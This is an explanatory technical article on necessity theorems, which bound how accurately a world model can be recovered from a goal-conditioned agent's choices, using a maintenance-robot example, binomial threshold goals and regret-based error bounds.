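# How the range of goals an agent can achieve bounds the accuracy of the world model it implies

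## What does it mean to say that a capable agent implies a model of its world?

A world model is a description of how an environment changes, especially how it responds to an agent's actions. Engineers write such models by hand, and AI systems learn them from data. An agent with a world model can predict how a plan will turn out before trying it. The term has no settled use. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that it is applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing an implicit model.

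A group of mathematical results, called necessity theorems, makes that last idea precise. Each shows that an agent can have a certain kind of competence only if certain facts about its environment can be inferred from how it acts. Many also bound how far a model computed from the agent's choices can differ from the true environment. The bound depends on what the agent can do and how well it does it.

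### Environments, goals and regret

The environment in most of these theorems is a controlled Markov process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s'|s,a) that taking a in s leads to state s'. It has no reward function, so it doesn't specify which outcomes are worth pursuing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds the standard conditions that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities stay the same over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The proof needs the last condition because it repeatedly returns the agent to the same state, which could be impossible if, for example, a door locked permanently behind it.

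The paper's running example is a maintenance robot with a faulty machine. The robot can repair the machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the intended result, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair is a sequential goal, a list of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and when they must occur, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. If the repair has three steps, its depth is 3, while fetching the engineer has depth 1. The order "repair it or fetch someone" joins the two sequences by "or", and its depth is that of the longer one, 3.

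The same order has a goal width of 2, because it offers two alternative sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) separates width from depth, which is useful because width greatly affects the number of possible goals. Two states and two actions make four state-action pairs, which form 16 possible sets. With three choices of time, that gives 48 possible sub-goals and 48² = 2,304 sequences of two sub-goals. If "or" can join any selection of these sequences, there are about 2 to the power 2,304 goals, a number with 694 digits. If it can join at most two, there are about 2.7 million. As depth increases, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially without a limit on width but only exponentially with this limit, so "all goals of depth n" is a far larger class than it sounds.

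A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input, so that the robot can act differently in the same corridor on different orders. Regret, written δ, measures its shortfall. In the goal theorems δ is the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent loses:

P(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best policy).

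Suppose that each of the three repair steps works with probability 0.9, that the robot finds an engineer with probability 0.6, and that it must choose one course. Repair succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that goes for the engineer succeeds with probability 0.6, which is 82% of the best possible, so its regret is 0.18. Because regret is relative to the best possible result, an agent can have zero regret on a goal that it almost always fails, provided that nobody could do better. Theorems about changes in the environment instead use the amount of expected utility lost.

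### Sufficiency and necessity

An agent with accurate transition probabilities and enough computation can work out a near-optimal policy for any of these goals. Control theory has long had proofs that such a model is sufficient, even for agents that see only part of the state. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that these proofs construct one good controller from a model and leave open whether a controller without a model could do as well. Brooks argued in 1991 that it could, since the world is its own best model and an agent can simply keep reacting to it. Richens and colleagues take up that argument and grant that systems trained without an explicit model have since done well across many tasks.

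In a necessity claim, we infer the model from good action. Suppose an observer knows that the engineer option succeeds with probability 0.6 and that the robot's regret is at most 0.1, but doesn't know the reliability q of a repair step. If the robot starts on the repair, the repair's chance of success, q³, must be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so q must be at least 0.81. In a world where q was 0.7, the same choice would have a success probability 43% below the best achievable. No policy that makes this choice can be competent in both worlds, so knowing that the robot is competent in the actual one gives the observer information about q.

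One choice by the agent gives only one loose inequality, but Richens and colleagues prove that a series of suitable either-or goals narrows down every transition probability in the environment. A proof's diagnostic goals are the particular goals used to infer a probability.

Inferring an agent's world model requires its goal as well as its policy. Planning computes a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy. The necessity theorems show how to recover the environment from the goal and the policy. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that one cannot recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

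The inference also needs a guarantee about the agent's performance in the true environment. By contrast, the classical representation theorems of decision theory let us attribute beliefs and a utility function to any agent whose preferences are consistent enough, but those beliefs may be wrong. Richens and colleagues say it may be possible to fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

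### Recovering a model and having one

The recovered model is the estimate of the transition probabilities computed from the agent's policy. To compute it, one gives the policy a goal, notes the first action, changes the goal slightly and repeats. This does not require running the environment or looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

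The difference is clear in a robot whose designer worked out the right action for every goal and history in advance and stored only the answers. This robot predicts nothing, yet the recovery procedure returns the same estimate from it as from a robot that plans, provided that both choose the same actions. In practice, the table of stored answers would be far too large. The forum essay *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* uses this to argue that once situations vary more than stored answers can cover, some part of the agent has to estimate the state of the environment and compute a response. That seems right, but the argument depends on a limit to memory, which the regret bounds don't include. Levine makes the same distinction for Richens and Everitt's 2024 causal theorem, which leaves open how the agent represents the recovered model internally, or whether it does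 so at all.

An agent may also have learned a great deal about its environment and still plan badly. Its regret is then high, and little can be inferred from its choices, though researchers might find the knowledge by examining the network's internal activations. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for this situation, in which the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own internal model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the internal model. But the variant assumes that the agent has such a model, so it cannot prove that agents must have one.

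### The good regulator theorem

The claim that control requires a model is much older than these results. Its best-known statement is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). A system produces an event s, a regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of s, r = h(s).

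To prove this, suppose that, for some s, the regulator chooses at random between two answers that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more frequent makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every answer that an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one answer for each s gives a function from s to r without changing the outcome. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

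The function h in r = h(s) can be constant. If a regulator's task is to keep a darkroom dark in any weather, it can leave the blind shut. This brings the entropy of the light level to zero, and no regulator is simpler. Since r is the same for every s, the shut blind is a model of the weather by this definition. Richens and colleagues dismiss the theorem as evidence for world models on this ground. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct, and one that merely copied s would also qualify.

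The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong, because they allow that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does prove a version for every good regulator, showing that an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on sensory input. But the model depends partly on the observer's choice of interpretation, and it may be trivial, which is how the theorem covers cases like the blind.

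The constant policy succeeds because the regulator has only one task, so Wentworth repairs the argument by giving it many. His regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only then receives further data that determine which "game" it must play. Suppose that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, at least one game has different best moves under the two. An optimal regulator's summary must then distinguish those distributions. If the summary must also be as small as possible, it encodes the probability distribution over states and nothing else. The regulator really stores this model, but the argument requires it to be exactly optimal and its summary to be as small as possible.

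No real agent can be expected to be exactly optimal. An agent that is permitted a small regret can treat two different environments alike wherever doing so adds less regret than the permitted amount. How much the agent can confuse them depends on the size of that regret, so the later theorems include error bounds as well as many goals.

### What "wider" and "more accurate" can mean

In the claim that an agent with a wider range of goals must have a more accurate model, both "wider" and "more accurate" are imprecise. The range can widen in at least five ways.

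| What grows | In the robot's case |
|---|---|
| Number of goals | The robot takes orders for ten machines instead of one |
| Goal depth, n | A repair has thirty steps instead of three |
| Transitions tested | Success on some order depends on the lift as well as on the tools |
| Number of reward functions | The owner scores the robot separately on speed, energy use and breakages |
| Range of distribution shifts | The robot still does well after a new supplier changes the spare parts |

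One of these quantities can be large while another is small. A thousand orders that concern only the repair bench test nothing about the lift, and a very long goal may test a single transition repeatedly, as the diagnostic goals do. The number of repetitions is the number of trials, N, which is easy to confuse with depth. In Cifuentes's construction, a goal with N trials has depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each trial.

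When goals are reward functions, the standard for comparing models becomes value equivalence, which holds if two models give the same values for a stated set of rewards and policies, even if they differ elsewhere. A distribution shift changes the environment itself, and the theorems model it as an intervention on the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem concerns agents that adapt to a large family of such interventions. In any of these cases, the environment may have goal-irrelevant state, meaning features, such as the colour of the machine's casing, that can change without changing which actions are best for any goal in the set. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states when its goals never test the difference.

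Fidelity, the closeness of the recovered model to the true environment, also has several meanings. A worst-case bound guarantees that every estimated transition probability is within some ε of the true one. A bound on the average error is much weaker. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues use in their experiment, has 100 state-action pairs and 2,000 transition probabilities. If each pair always leads to the same next state, a model can be completely wrong about ten pairs and exactly right about the other ninety, yet have an average error of only 0.01.

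Relative error is the absolute error divided by the true probability, and it matters most for rare events. If a repair step starts a fire once in a thousand attempts and the model's estimate is 11 in a thousand, the absolute error is 0.01 but the relative error is 10. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on absolute error allows the relative error to become very large for improbable transitions, so an agent with some regret or a limited goal depth need not have learned those transitions at all.

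We can also measure in bits how much a policy reveals about its environment. If 1,024 environments were equally likely beforehand and only 32 are compatible with the agent's competence, the policy reveals five bits. This number is the same whether the 32 environments are nearly identical or very different, so it does not give a bound on ε without further assumptions about which environments were possible beforehand.

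## How does an agent's choice between two goals reveal a transition probability?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, give a bound on ε that covers every transition in the environment. (The paper's later title has "contain" instead of "need".) Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent whose regret is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. From the agent's policy alone, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P = P(s'|s,a), and the estimate satisfies

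|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

As stated earlier, the environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. The proof is a procedure for estimating one transition probability at a time from the agent's choices between goals.

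### An order that depends on one probability

Suppose that the robot stands at the open machine, ready to fit a valve, and that the valve seats properly with probability P. To find P, the observer gives the robot an order with two alternatives:

- sound the horn, then fit the valve ten times, with at most two attempts succeeding; or
- flash the lamp, then fit the valve ten times, with more than two attempts succeeding.

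Here the number of trials, N, is 10 and the threshold, k, is 2. The horn and the lamp have no effect on the valve. They make the robot commit to one alternative, because sounding the horn first rules out the lamp alternative, and starting with anything other than the horn or the lamp fails both. The first action therefore shows which alternative the robot is pursuing, so the observer can stop there, without anyone having to fit a valve.

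The robot has no influence over whether an attempt succeeds. All it can do between attempts is take the valve out and return to its starting position. Some policy achieves this with probability 1: it follows a route that has a non-zero chance of working and, whenever a step goes wrong, sets out again from wherever it has ended up. The order has no deadline, so delays cost nothing. The number of successes, X, then follows a binomial distribution, in which exactly r successes have probability

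P(X = r) = [N! / (r!(N − r)!)] × P^r × (1 − P)^(N − r).

The best achievable chance of satisfying the horn alternative is P(X ≤ k), and for the lamp alternative it is P(X > k).

To prove that no other policy does better, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to the starting position. An extra option can't lower the best achievable probability, and even with this action, it is only the binomial value. The slow policy reaches that value in the real environment, so it is optimal. Each alternative's best chance of success therefore depends on the environment only through P. The rest of the factory, however complicated, doesn't affect which alternative is more likely to succeed.

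The proof assumes a deterministic agent so that it can treat the first action as a commitment. A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose between horn and lamp could satisfy every such order with at least half the best achievable probability, and its choices would reveal nothing about P. For this reason, Cifuentes has to assume δ < 1/2 when he extends the theorem to random policies. He also drops the assumption that the agent observes the whole state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also drop this assumption, for environments that can return to an earlier situation.

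### Where the robot switches

The observer repeats the order with different values of k. When k is 0, the horn alternative requires ten failures in a row, which is unlikely unless P is small. When k is 10, the horn alternative succeeds whatever happens. A competent robot must switch from lamp to horn somewhere in between.

The table below shows the chances around the switch when P = 0.3. The last column gives the regret of a robot that picks the less likely alternative.

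| k | At most k successes (horn) | More than k successes (lamp) | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.82 |

An optimal robot flashes its lamp at k = 2 and sounds its horn at k = 3. Let k\* be the value at which it first chooses the horn, here 3. For an optimal agent, k\* is the median of X, which means that X ≥ k\* and X ≤ k\* each have probability at least 1/2. The estimate of P is k\*/N = 0.3.

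The estimate is exactly right only because 0.3 is a multiple of 1/10. Ten trials narrow P to a range of about 0.26 to 0.36, because an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any P in that range.

Allowing a regret of 0.3 can't move the switch, because every wrong choice in the table has a higher regret. If the robot's regret may be as high as 0.4, it can sound the horn at k = 2, which lowers k\* to 2 and the estimate to 0.2. It still can't choose the lamp at k = 3 unless the permitted regret is at least 0.46. If an observer sees a switch at 3 and knows only that δ is at most 0.4, the range of possible values of P widens to about 0.22 to 0.40.

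Richens and colleagues suggest that the observer can use repeated halving instead of trying every k. If the robot chooses the lamp at one threshold and the horn at a higher one, it must switch between two neighbouring thresholds somewhere in that range, and repeated halving finds that pair. With N = 50, six questions are enough for each transition. The environment in the paper's experiment has 2,000 transitions, so modelling all of it would take about 12,000 questions, each about the robot's first action.

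### From the switch to the bound

The general argument replaces the table with two inequalities. A robot that sounds its horn at threshold k has a chance of success of at most P(X ≤ k), while it could have had P(X > k) by flashing its lamp. Its regret is at most δ, so

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this rearranges to P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The same reasoning applies to a robot that flashes its lamp at k − 1. At the switch, then, both

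P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

When δ = 0, the fraction is 1/2 and k\* is the median. When δ = 0.4, the fraction is 0.375, so the 0.383 in the table is just large enough to allow the horn at k = 2.

It remains to show that k\* is close to NP, the average number of successes. Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality: for any distribution, the chance of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). X has a chance of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of reaching k\*, and putting this into the inequality shows that k\* can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry it can't be further below. The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), so

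|k\* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N gives the error in k\*/N. A goal with N trials has depth n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1. The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from converting trials into depth.

For P = 0.3, the permitted error is as follows.

| Depth n (trials N) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10) | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 | no information |
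| 101 (50) | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.205 | 0.648 |
| 1,001 (500) | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 (5,000) | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Halving the error bound takes four times the depth. Regret has little effect until it is large. Reducing δ from 0.5 to 0 lowers the bound by 29%, as much as doubling the depth would, but an agent with a regret of 0.99 needs ten times the depth of one with 0.9 for the same bound. At n = 1 the denominator is zero, so the theorem gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that one-step goals need not reveal anything.

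Even an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate reveals something about the transition probability, because as N grows, the worse alternative becomes almost certain to fail for almost every k. With P = 0.3 and 1,000 trials, the chance of at most 250 successes is about 0.0003. A robot that chose the horn at k = 250 would lose more than 99.9% of the achievable success probability, which even a regret limit of 0.99 rules out. Richens and colleagues conclude that, for any regret limit below 1, an agent that satisfies the limit at sufficient depth must encode an arbitrarily accurate model.

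The bound is also zero when P is 0 or 1, and this is correct. If a transition never happens, the lamp alternative cannot succeed at any k, so every agent with δ < 1 sounds its horn from k = 0 onwards and the estimate is exactly 0. The published pseudocode instead starts at k = 1 and returns (k\* − 1/2)/N, which gives 1/(2N) for an impossible transition.

### Why low regret gives a different rate

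Theorem 1 has a second part, for agents with small regret and deep goals. In that range the error scales as

O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

A perfect agent switches between the two goals at the median of a binomial distribution, which is never more than one step from the mean, so the error in the estimated transition probability can't exceed 1/N. The general bound is much looser, since it is still of order 1/√n for a perfect agent.

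The general bound is so much weaker because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape and guarantees only that the median is within one standard deviation of the mean. The standard deviation grows in proportion to √N, so dividing by N gives an error of order 1/√N. Richens and colleagues accept the weaker bound because its formula holds for every δ, P and N.

For small δ they use the shape of the distribution. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a sum of independent trials can be from the normal curve, X is nearly normal when NP(1 − P) is large. A small regret lowers the fraction (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) from 1/2 to about 1/2 − δ/4. Near its centre, the cumulative normal curve rises by about 0.4 for each standard deviation. To change the cumulative probability by δ/4, the switch therefore moves about 0.63δ standard deviations, and division by N gives

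0.63 × δ × √( P(1 − P)/N ),

which is the δ/√n term. The switch must also be at a whole number, and the normal curve is only an approximation. Together these cost at most about three steps however large N is, and three steps out of N give the 1/n term.

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 500 trials, the general bound is 0.022, while the two terms of the sharper estimate add up to about 0.007. With 50,000 trials, the figures are 0.0022 and 0.0002. The sharper estimate also reflects the effect of regret better. Halving δ to 0.05 halves the estimate's first term but lowers the general bound by less than 3%.

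Chebyshev's inequality also gives a loose bound when regret is high. For δ = 0.99, P = 0.3 and 1,000 trials, the general bound on the error is 0.145. The normal approximation puts the switch within about 34 steps of 300, which is an error of 0.034. So the formula in Theorem 1 is a valid guarantee, but it doesn't predict the recovered model's accuracy well.

The diagnostic goals also limit how fast the error shrinks as n grows. Cifuentes uses orders with only two sequences each, compares them differently, and gets an error that scales as log n/n from a deterministic agent.

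### Rare transitions

The permitted absolute error shrinks as P approaches 0, but only as √P, so it eventually exceeds P itself. Suppose that a repair attempt starts a fire with probability P = 0.001, and that the robot's regret is at most 0.1 on goals of depth 1,000. The bound is

√( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / (999 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.0015.

The procedure returns an estimate of 0, which is within this distance of the truth. A depth of 1,000 allows 499 trials, and the chance of no fire in 499 trials is 0.607, so even a perfect robot bets on "no fires" and switches at k = 0. A robot that treated fire as impossible would give the same answer as the perfect robot to every one of these orders.

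A perfect robot first bets on at least one fire when N reaches 693, a goal depth of 1,387. The observer learns from this that fires happen, but little about how often. The bound guarantees an error of at most half of P only at a depth of about 8,900, or nearly nine million for a one-in-a-million event. The depth needed for a given relative error grows in inverse proportion to P.

Richens and colleagues conclude that rare transitions can go unlearned, which they say fits the intuition that weaker agents need only a sparse model of the common transitions. The conclusion holds if we know only that the agent is competent on the diagnostic goals for the transition in question. But Theorem 1 assumes competence on every goal of depth n, and some of those goals test rare events more efficiently than the diagnostic goals do.

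Suppose the observer knows that the factory's lift comes at the first call half the time. The observer orders the robot either to sound its horn and have the next repair attempt start a fire, or to flash its lamp and have the lift come at the first call m times in a row. For m = 11, the lift succeeds with probability 0.0005, about half the probability of a fire, so a robot with a regret of at most 0.1 must sound its horn. For m = 9, the lift succeeds with probability 0.002, twice that of a fire, so the robot must flash its lamp. The observer can infer from these two choices that P, the probability of a fire, is between about 0.0004 and 0.0022. The goals have a depth of 23, and a robot that treated fires as impossible would make the wrong choice for m = 11.

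This works because regret is measured relative to the best achievable probability, so a robot that picks the less likely of two very unlikely outcomes still loses half of that probability. In practice the mistake would hardly matter, since the robot would fail nearly every time whatever it chose, and few people would test for it. It is therefore reasonable to expect the sparse model for real agents, but the theorem's full assumption is stronger than its error bound shows.

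### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, however large the bound, so containing a model is a matter of degree. For example, an agent with a regret of 0.9 at depth 21 has a model whose entries may be wrong by 0.46.

The recovery procedure in Theorem 1 is the same for every environment, and its only source of information about a particular environment is the agent's policy, so the information it recovers must come from the agent. Researchers who look for a model inside a neural network usually train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to predict states of the environment from the network's activations. The probe learns from examples of those states, so it can be unclear how much of the result was in the network and how much the probe learned from the examples.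 The procedure in Theorem 1 avoids this ambiguity because it isn't trained on such examples.

The robot with stored answers, described earlier, also passes the test. For the valve, its table lists one answer per threshold: lamp for the first three, then horn for every higher k. We could replace that column with the number 3, which gives 3/10 as the estimate of P. A table that answers all the diagnostic orders well therefore contains the transition probabilities in an inefficient form. But the robot only looks up its answers, and an observer has to do the calculation that turns them into a prediction about valves.

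Richens and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about what the agent knows, but they state the result more boldly elsewhere. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses "need" in its title and states in its text that general agents "are" world models. The later text makes the more careful claim that the policy contains the information required to simulate the environment. The conference poster reduces the result to "Agents = World models", and the lay summary concludes that there is "no capability without understanding".

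The proof supports the word "contain". "Understanding" suggests that the agent uses its model to work out consequences, which the stored table does not do. "Need" is correct if it means that no policy can be this competent without determining the model, but misleading if it suggests that the model must come first and produce the competence. It is also misleading to claim that an agent must have *learned* a model, because the proof does not concern training and would apply equally to a policy written by hand. The theorem does not rule out training methods that never build an explicit model, but if such a method produces a sufficiently competent agent, the resulting policy will encode a model.

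Even the claim about simulation needs care, because the bound applies to single steps. Suppose a repair has thirty steps that each work with probability 0.9. For a regret of 0.1 and a depth of 501, Theorem 1 guarantees that each estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability. If the model estimates 0.92 for every step, it predicts that the whole repair will succeed with probability 0.082, when the true figure is 0.042. The actual estimates would probably be more accurate than the bound requires, but because the bound allows this error, it does not guarantee that a planner using the recovered model would do as well as the original agent.

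The estimated probabilities of an action's outcomes may not sum to 1, because the procedure estimates each one separately. For example, if an action has three equally likely outcomes, ten trials give 0.3 for each and a total of 0.9. An observer who wants to run the model has to rescale the estimates first.

### Recovering what the agent believes

So far the agent's competence has been competence in the real environment, and the recovered model has been a model of that environment. In the variant for agents that act on an internal model, M, the regret condition uses P_M, the probabilities calculated with M:

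P_M(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P_M(success),

where the maximum is over all policies. Here δ measures how badly the agent plans with the model it has. The proof goes through unchanged, and the procedure returns M to within the same error.

Suppose that the true probability of seating the valve is 0.3 but the robot's model puts it at 0.5. Under the model, the probability of at most four successes in ten is 0.377, and the probability of at most five is 0.623, so the robot switches at k\* = 5 and the observer recovers 0.5. At k = 4, the robot flashes its lamp, which succeeds with probability 0.15 in the real environment, when the horn would have succeeded with probability 0.85. Its regret is 0.82.

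An observer can't tell from the answers alone which of the two theorems applies. A switch at 5 could come from a competent robot in a world where P is 0.5, or from a consistent but mistaken robot in a world where P is 0.3. The observer needs independent evidence that the robot performs well to treat the result as a fact about the valve. Treating it as the robot's belief requires assuming that the robot has a model and plans with it fairly consistently.

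Those assumptions are weaker than the usual ones for inferring beliefs from choices. Savage's 1954 representation theorem, the best-known result of this kind, requires an agent to rank all its options and satisfy strong axioms of rationality. Here the observer only needs to know which option the agent picks, and δ allows for mistakes in planning.

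## Does the bound need many goals, long goals or particular goals?

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent does well on every goal of depth n or less, which is an enormous class. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 101, which allows 50 trials, the number of possible sequences of sub-goals has 3,089 digits. The number of goals is 2 raised to the number of sequences.

The proof uses hardly any of them. Richens and colleagues point out that it needs competence on only about N goals for each transition, one for each threshold k at which the agent might switch from one alternative to the other. There are |A||S|² transitions, so 50 trials, 5 actions and 20 states give

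N|A||S|² = 50 × 5 × 20² = 100,000 diagnostic goals.

Only 4,000 of these goals supply the inequalities behind the bound, two for each transition, at the thresholds on either side of the switch. The rest only help the observer find the switch. Its position depends on the transition probability the observer is trying to learn, so nobody can pick out the 4,000 in advance, and the assumption of competence has to cover all the thresholds.

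The bound therefore depends only on n, δ and P, not on the number of goals. Extra goals can still help because of what they compare, as the comparison between a fire and the lift did.

The diagnostic goals are few but very wide. The formal language has no way to count, so a goal such as "at most two of ten attempts succeed" has to list every sequence of successes and failures that satisfies it. The two alternatives together list 1,024 sequences for ten attempts and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

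### Perfect at 21 million goals

An agent can also be optimal on millions of goals without its policy revealing any transition probability. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues covers myopic agents, which are competent only at goals decided by the very next state. Each such goal is a set of acceptable next states, since joining goals with "or" just merges their sets. With 20 states there are 2²⁰ sets for each starting state, or about 21 million goals in total. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal on all of them, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

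In the proof, the agent needs only a table that gives, for each starting state and each set of next states, the action most likely to lead into that set. The proof then uses an environment where, from any given state, all five actions have the same probabilities of leading to each next state. Every action is then equally good for every one-step goal, so every possible table is optimal, including the one the observer has been given. This is true whatever the shared probabilities are. The observer can't rule out that the real environment is of this kind, and so can't exclude any value for a transition probability.

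Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from a myopic policy. This holds for each probability on its own, but the policy does rule out some environments. If the robot seats a valve with the press when it could have used the hammer, the press must work at least as often as the hammer, though both might work nearly always or almost never.

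The theorem also assumes that the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment. Suppose instead that the observer knows that a wheel beside the machine is fair, with 100 equal slots. The robot has one step to either fit the valve or make the wheel stop in one of the first j slots. Fitting the valve succeeds with probability P and spinning the wheel succeeds with probability j/100, so a perfect robot switches from the valve to the wheel as j passes 100P. A binary search over j would find P to within 0.01 from about seven of the robot's choices, each for a goal of depth 1. For P = 0.3, Theorem 1 guarantees the same accuracy only at a depth of about 4,200.

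### What depth is for

If one-step goals can be this informative, depth must have effects other than making the task harder. It has two, and the wheel example helps to separate them.

The diagnostic goals use repetition to measure P. Without a wheel of known odds to compare with P, an observer can instead compare different numbers of successes on the same transition. Ten trials divide the range from 0 to 1 into about ten parts, and a hundred trials into about a hundred. This method needs no outside knowledge, so Theorem 1 can hold for every environment that meets its conditions.

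Repetition also increases the regret from a wrong choice. If P is 0.3 and the robot's regret may be as high as 0.1, it can choose the wheel with only 27 winning slots, or stay with the valve when there are 33. The observer's estimate may then be off by 0.03, however finely someone divides the wheel. If the order instead requires ten valves seated in a row or ten winning spins in a row, spinning with 29 winning slots succeeds with probability 0.29¹⁰. This is 29% below 0.3¹⁰, which exceeds the permitted 10%, so the robot must choose the valve at 29 slots and, similarly, the wheel at 31. In general, a run of r trials reduces the relative error due to regret to about δ/r.

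Depth has neither effect if the goal leaves the agent nothing to choose. Suppose there is only one way to fit the valve, and the robot must do it successfully a hundred times in a row, which is a goal of depth 200. The robot will make the same attempts whether P is 0.3 or 0.9, so nobody can tell from its actions which value is correct.

### Betting on runs

Thresholds such as "at most two of ten" are only one way to use repetition. Cifuentes replaces them with goals of width 2, which offer just two sequences. In the robot's case, the order is to sound the horn and then seat the valve r times in a row, or to flash the lamp and then fail m times in a row. The best achievable probabilities are P^r and (1 − P)^m. (The opening lines of the proof swap the labels for success and failure, which doesn't affect the argument.)

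The observer first has the robot choose between one success and one failure. A perfect robot's choice shows whether P is above or below 1/2. Suppose P is below 1/2; otherwise, success and failure swap roles. The observer then fixes the number of failures at N and varies r. For P = 0.3 and N = 10, the chances are as follows.

| r | r successes in a row | Ten failures in a row | Regret of the worse choice |
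|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.028 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.71 |

A perfect robot bets on successes up to r = 2 and on failures from r = 3. The observer learns that P² ≥ (1 − P)¹⁰ ≥ P³, so P is between 0.245 and 0.302. The threshold goals with ten trials gave a wider range, about 0.26 to 0.36.

To get a general bound, Cifuentes takes logarithms. The robot prefers r successes to N failures exactly when

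r/N ≤ log(1 − P)/log P.

We call the right-hand side α. As r goes from 0 to N, the value at which the robot switches determines α to within 1/N. The observer then converts α back into P. Since α increases with P, each interval for α gives an interval for P, but the interval for P can be wider, and the widening gets worse as P approaches 0.

Cifuentes therefore deals with very small probabilities separately. If the robot would rather bet on N failures in a row than on a single success, then P ≤ (1 − P)^N. For N = 50 this means that P is at most 0.056, and in general it is at most of order log N/N, so the observer estimates it as 0. If the robot prefers the single success, P must be at least 1/(N + 1). Above that value the conversion stretches the interval by a factor of at most 2 log(N + 1), with natural logarithms, and the error is at most

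2 log(N + 1)/N.

This is the O(log n/n) rate, and it requires about N + 2 orders for each transition. Each order has at most two sequences and a depth of at most 2N + 1.

For an agent with zero regret and P = 0.3, Cifuentes's result improves on the general bound of Theorem 1 only after about 900 trials, though he calls it a clear improvement on the theorem. At 50 trials, his formula gives 0.157 and the general bound gives 0.065. The sharper part of Theorem 1, which applies to nearly perfect agents and deep goals, has an error of order 1/n when regret is zero, which is better than the log n/n of his formula.

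The main gain is for agents with some regret. Each extra success in a run multiplies the chance of completing it by P, so a tolerated loss of a fraction δ is equivalent to only log(1 − δ)/log P extra successes. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.3 that is 0.09 of a success, and it does not depend on the length of the run of failures. With thresholds, the same regret moves the switch by a fixed fraction of a standard deviation, and the standard deviation grows with √N. Cifuentes proves that the log n/n rate holds for any fixed δ below 1/2, though he needs runs of up to 3N successes and therefore a depth of 6N + 1. He thinks deterministic agents with higher regret would probably give a similar result.

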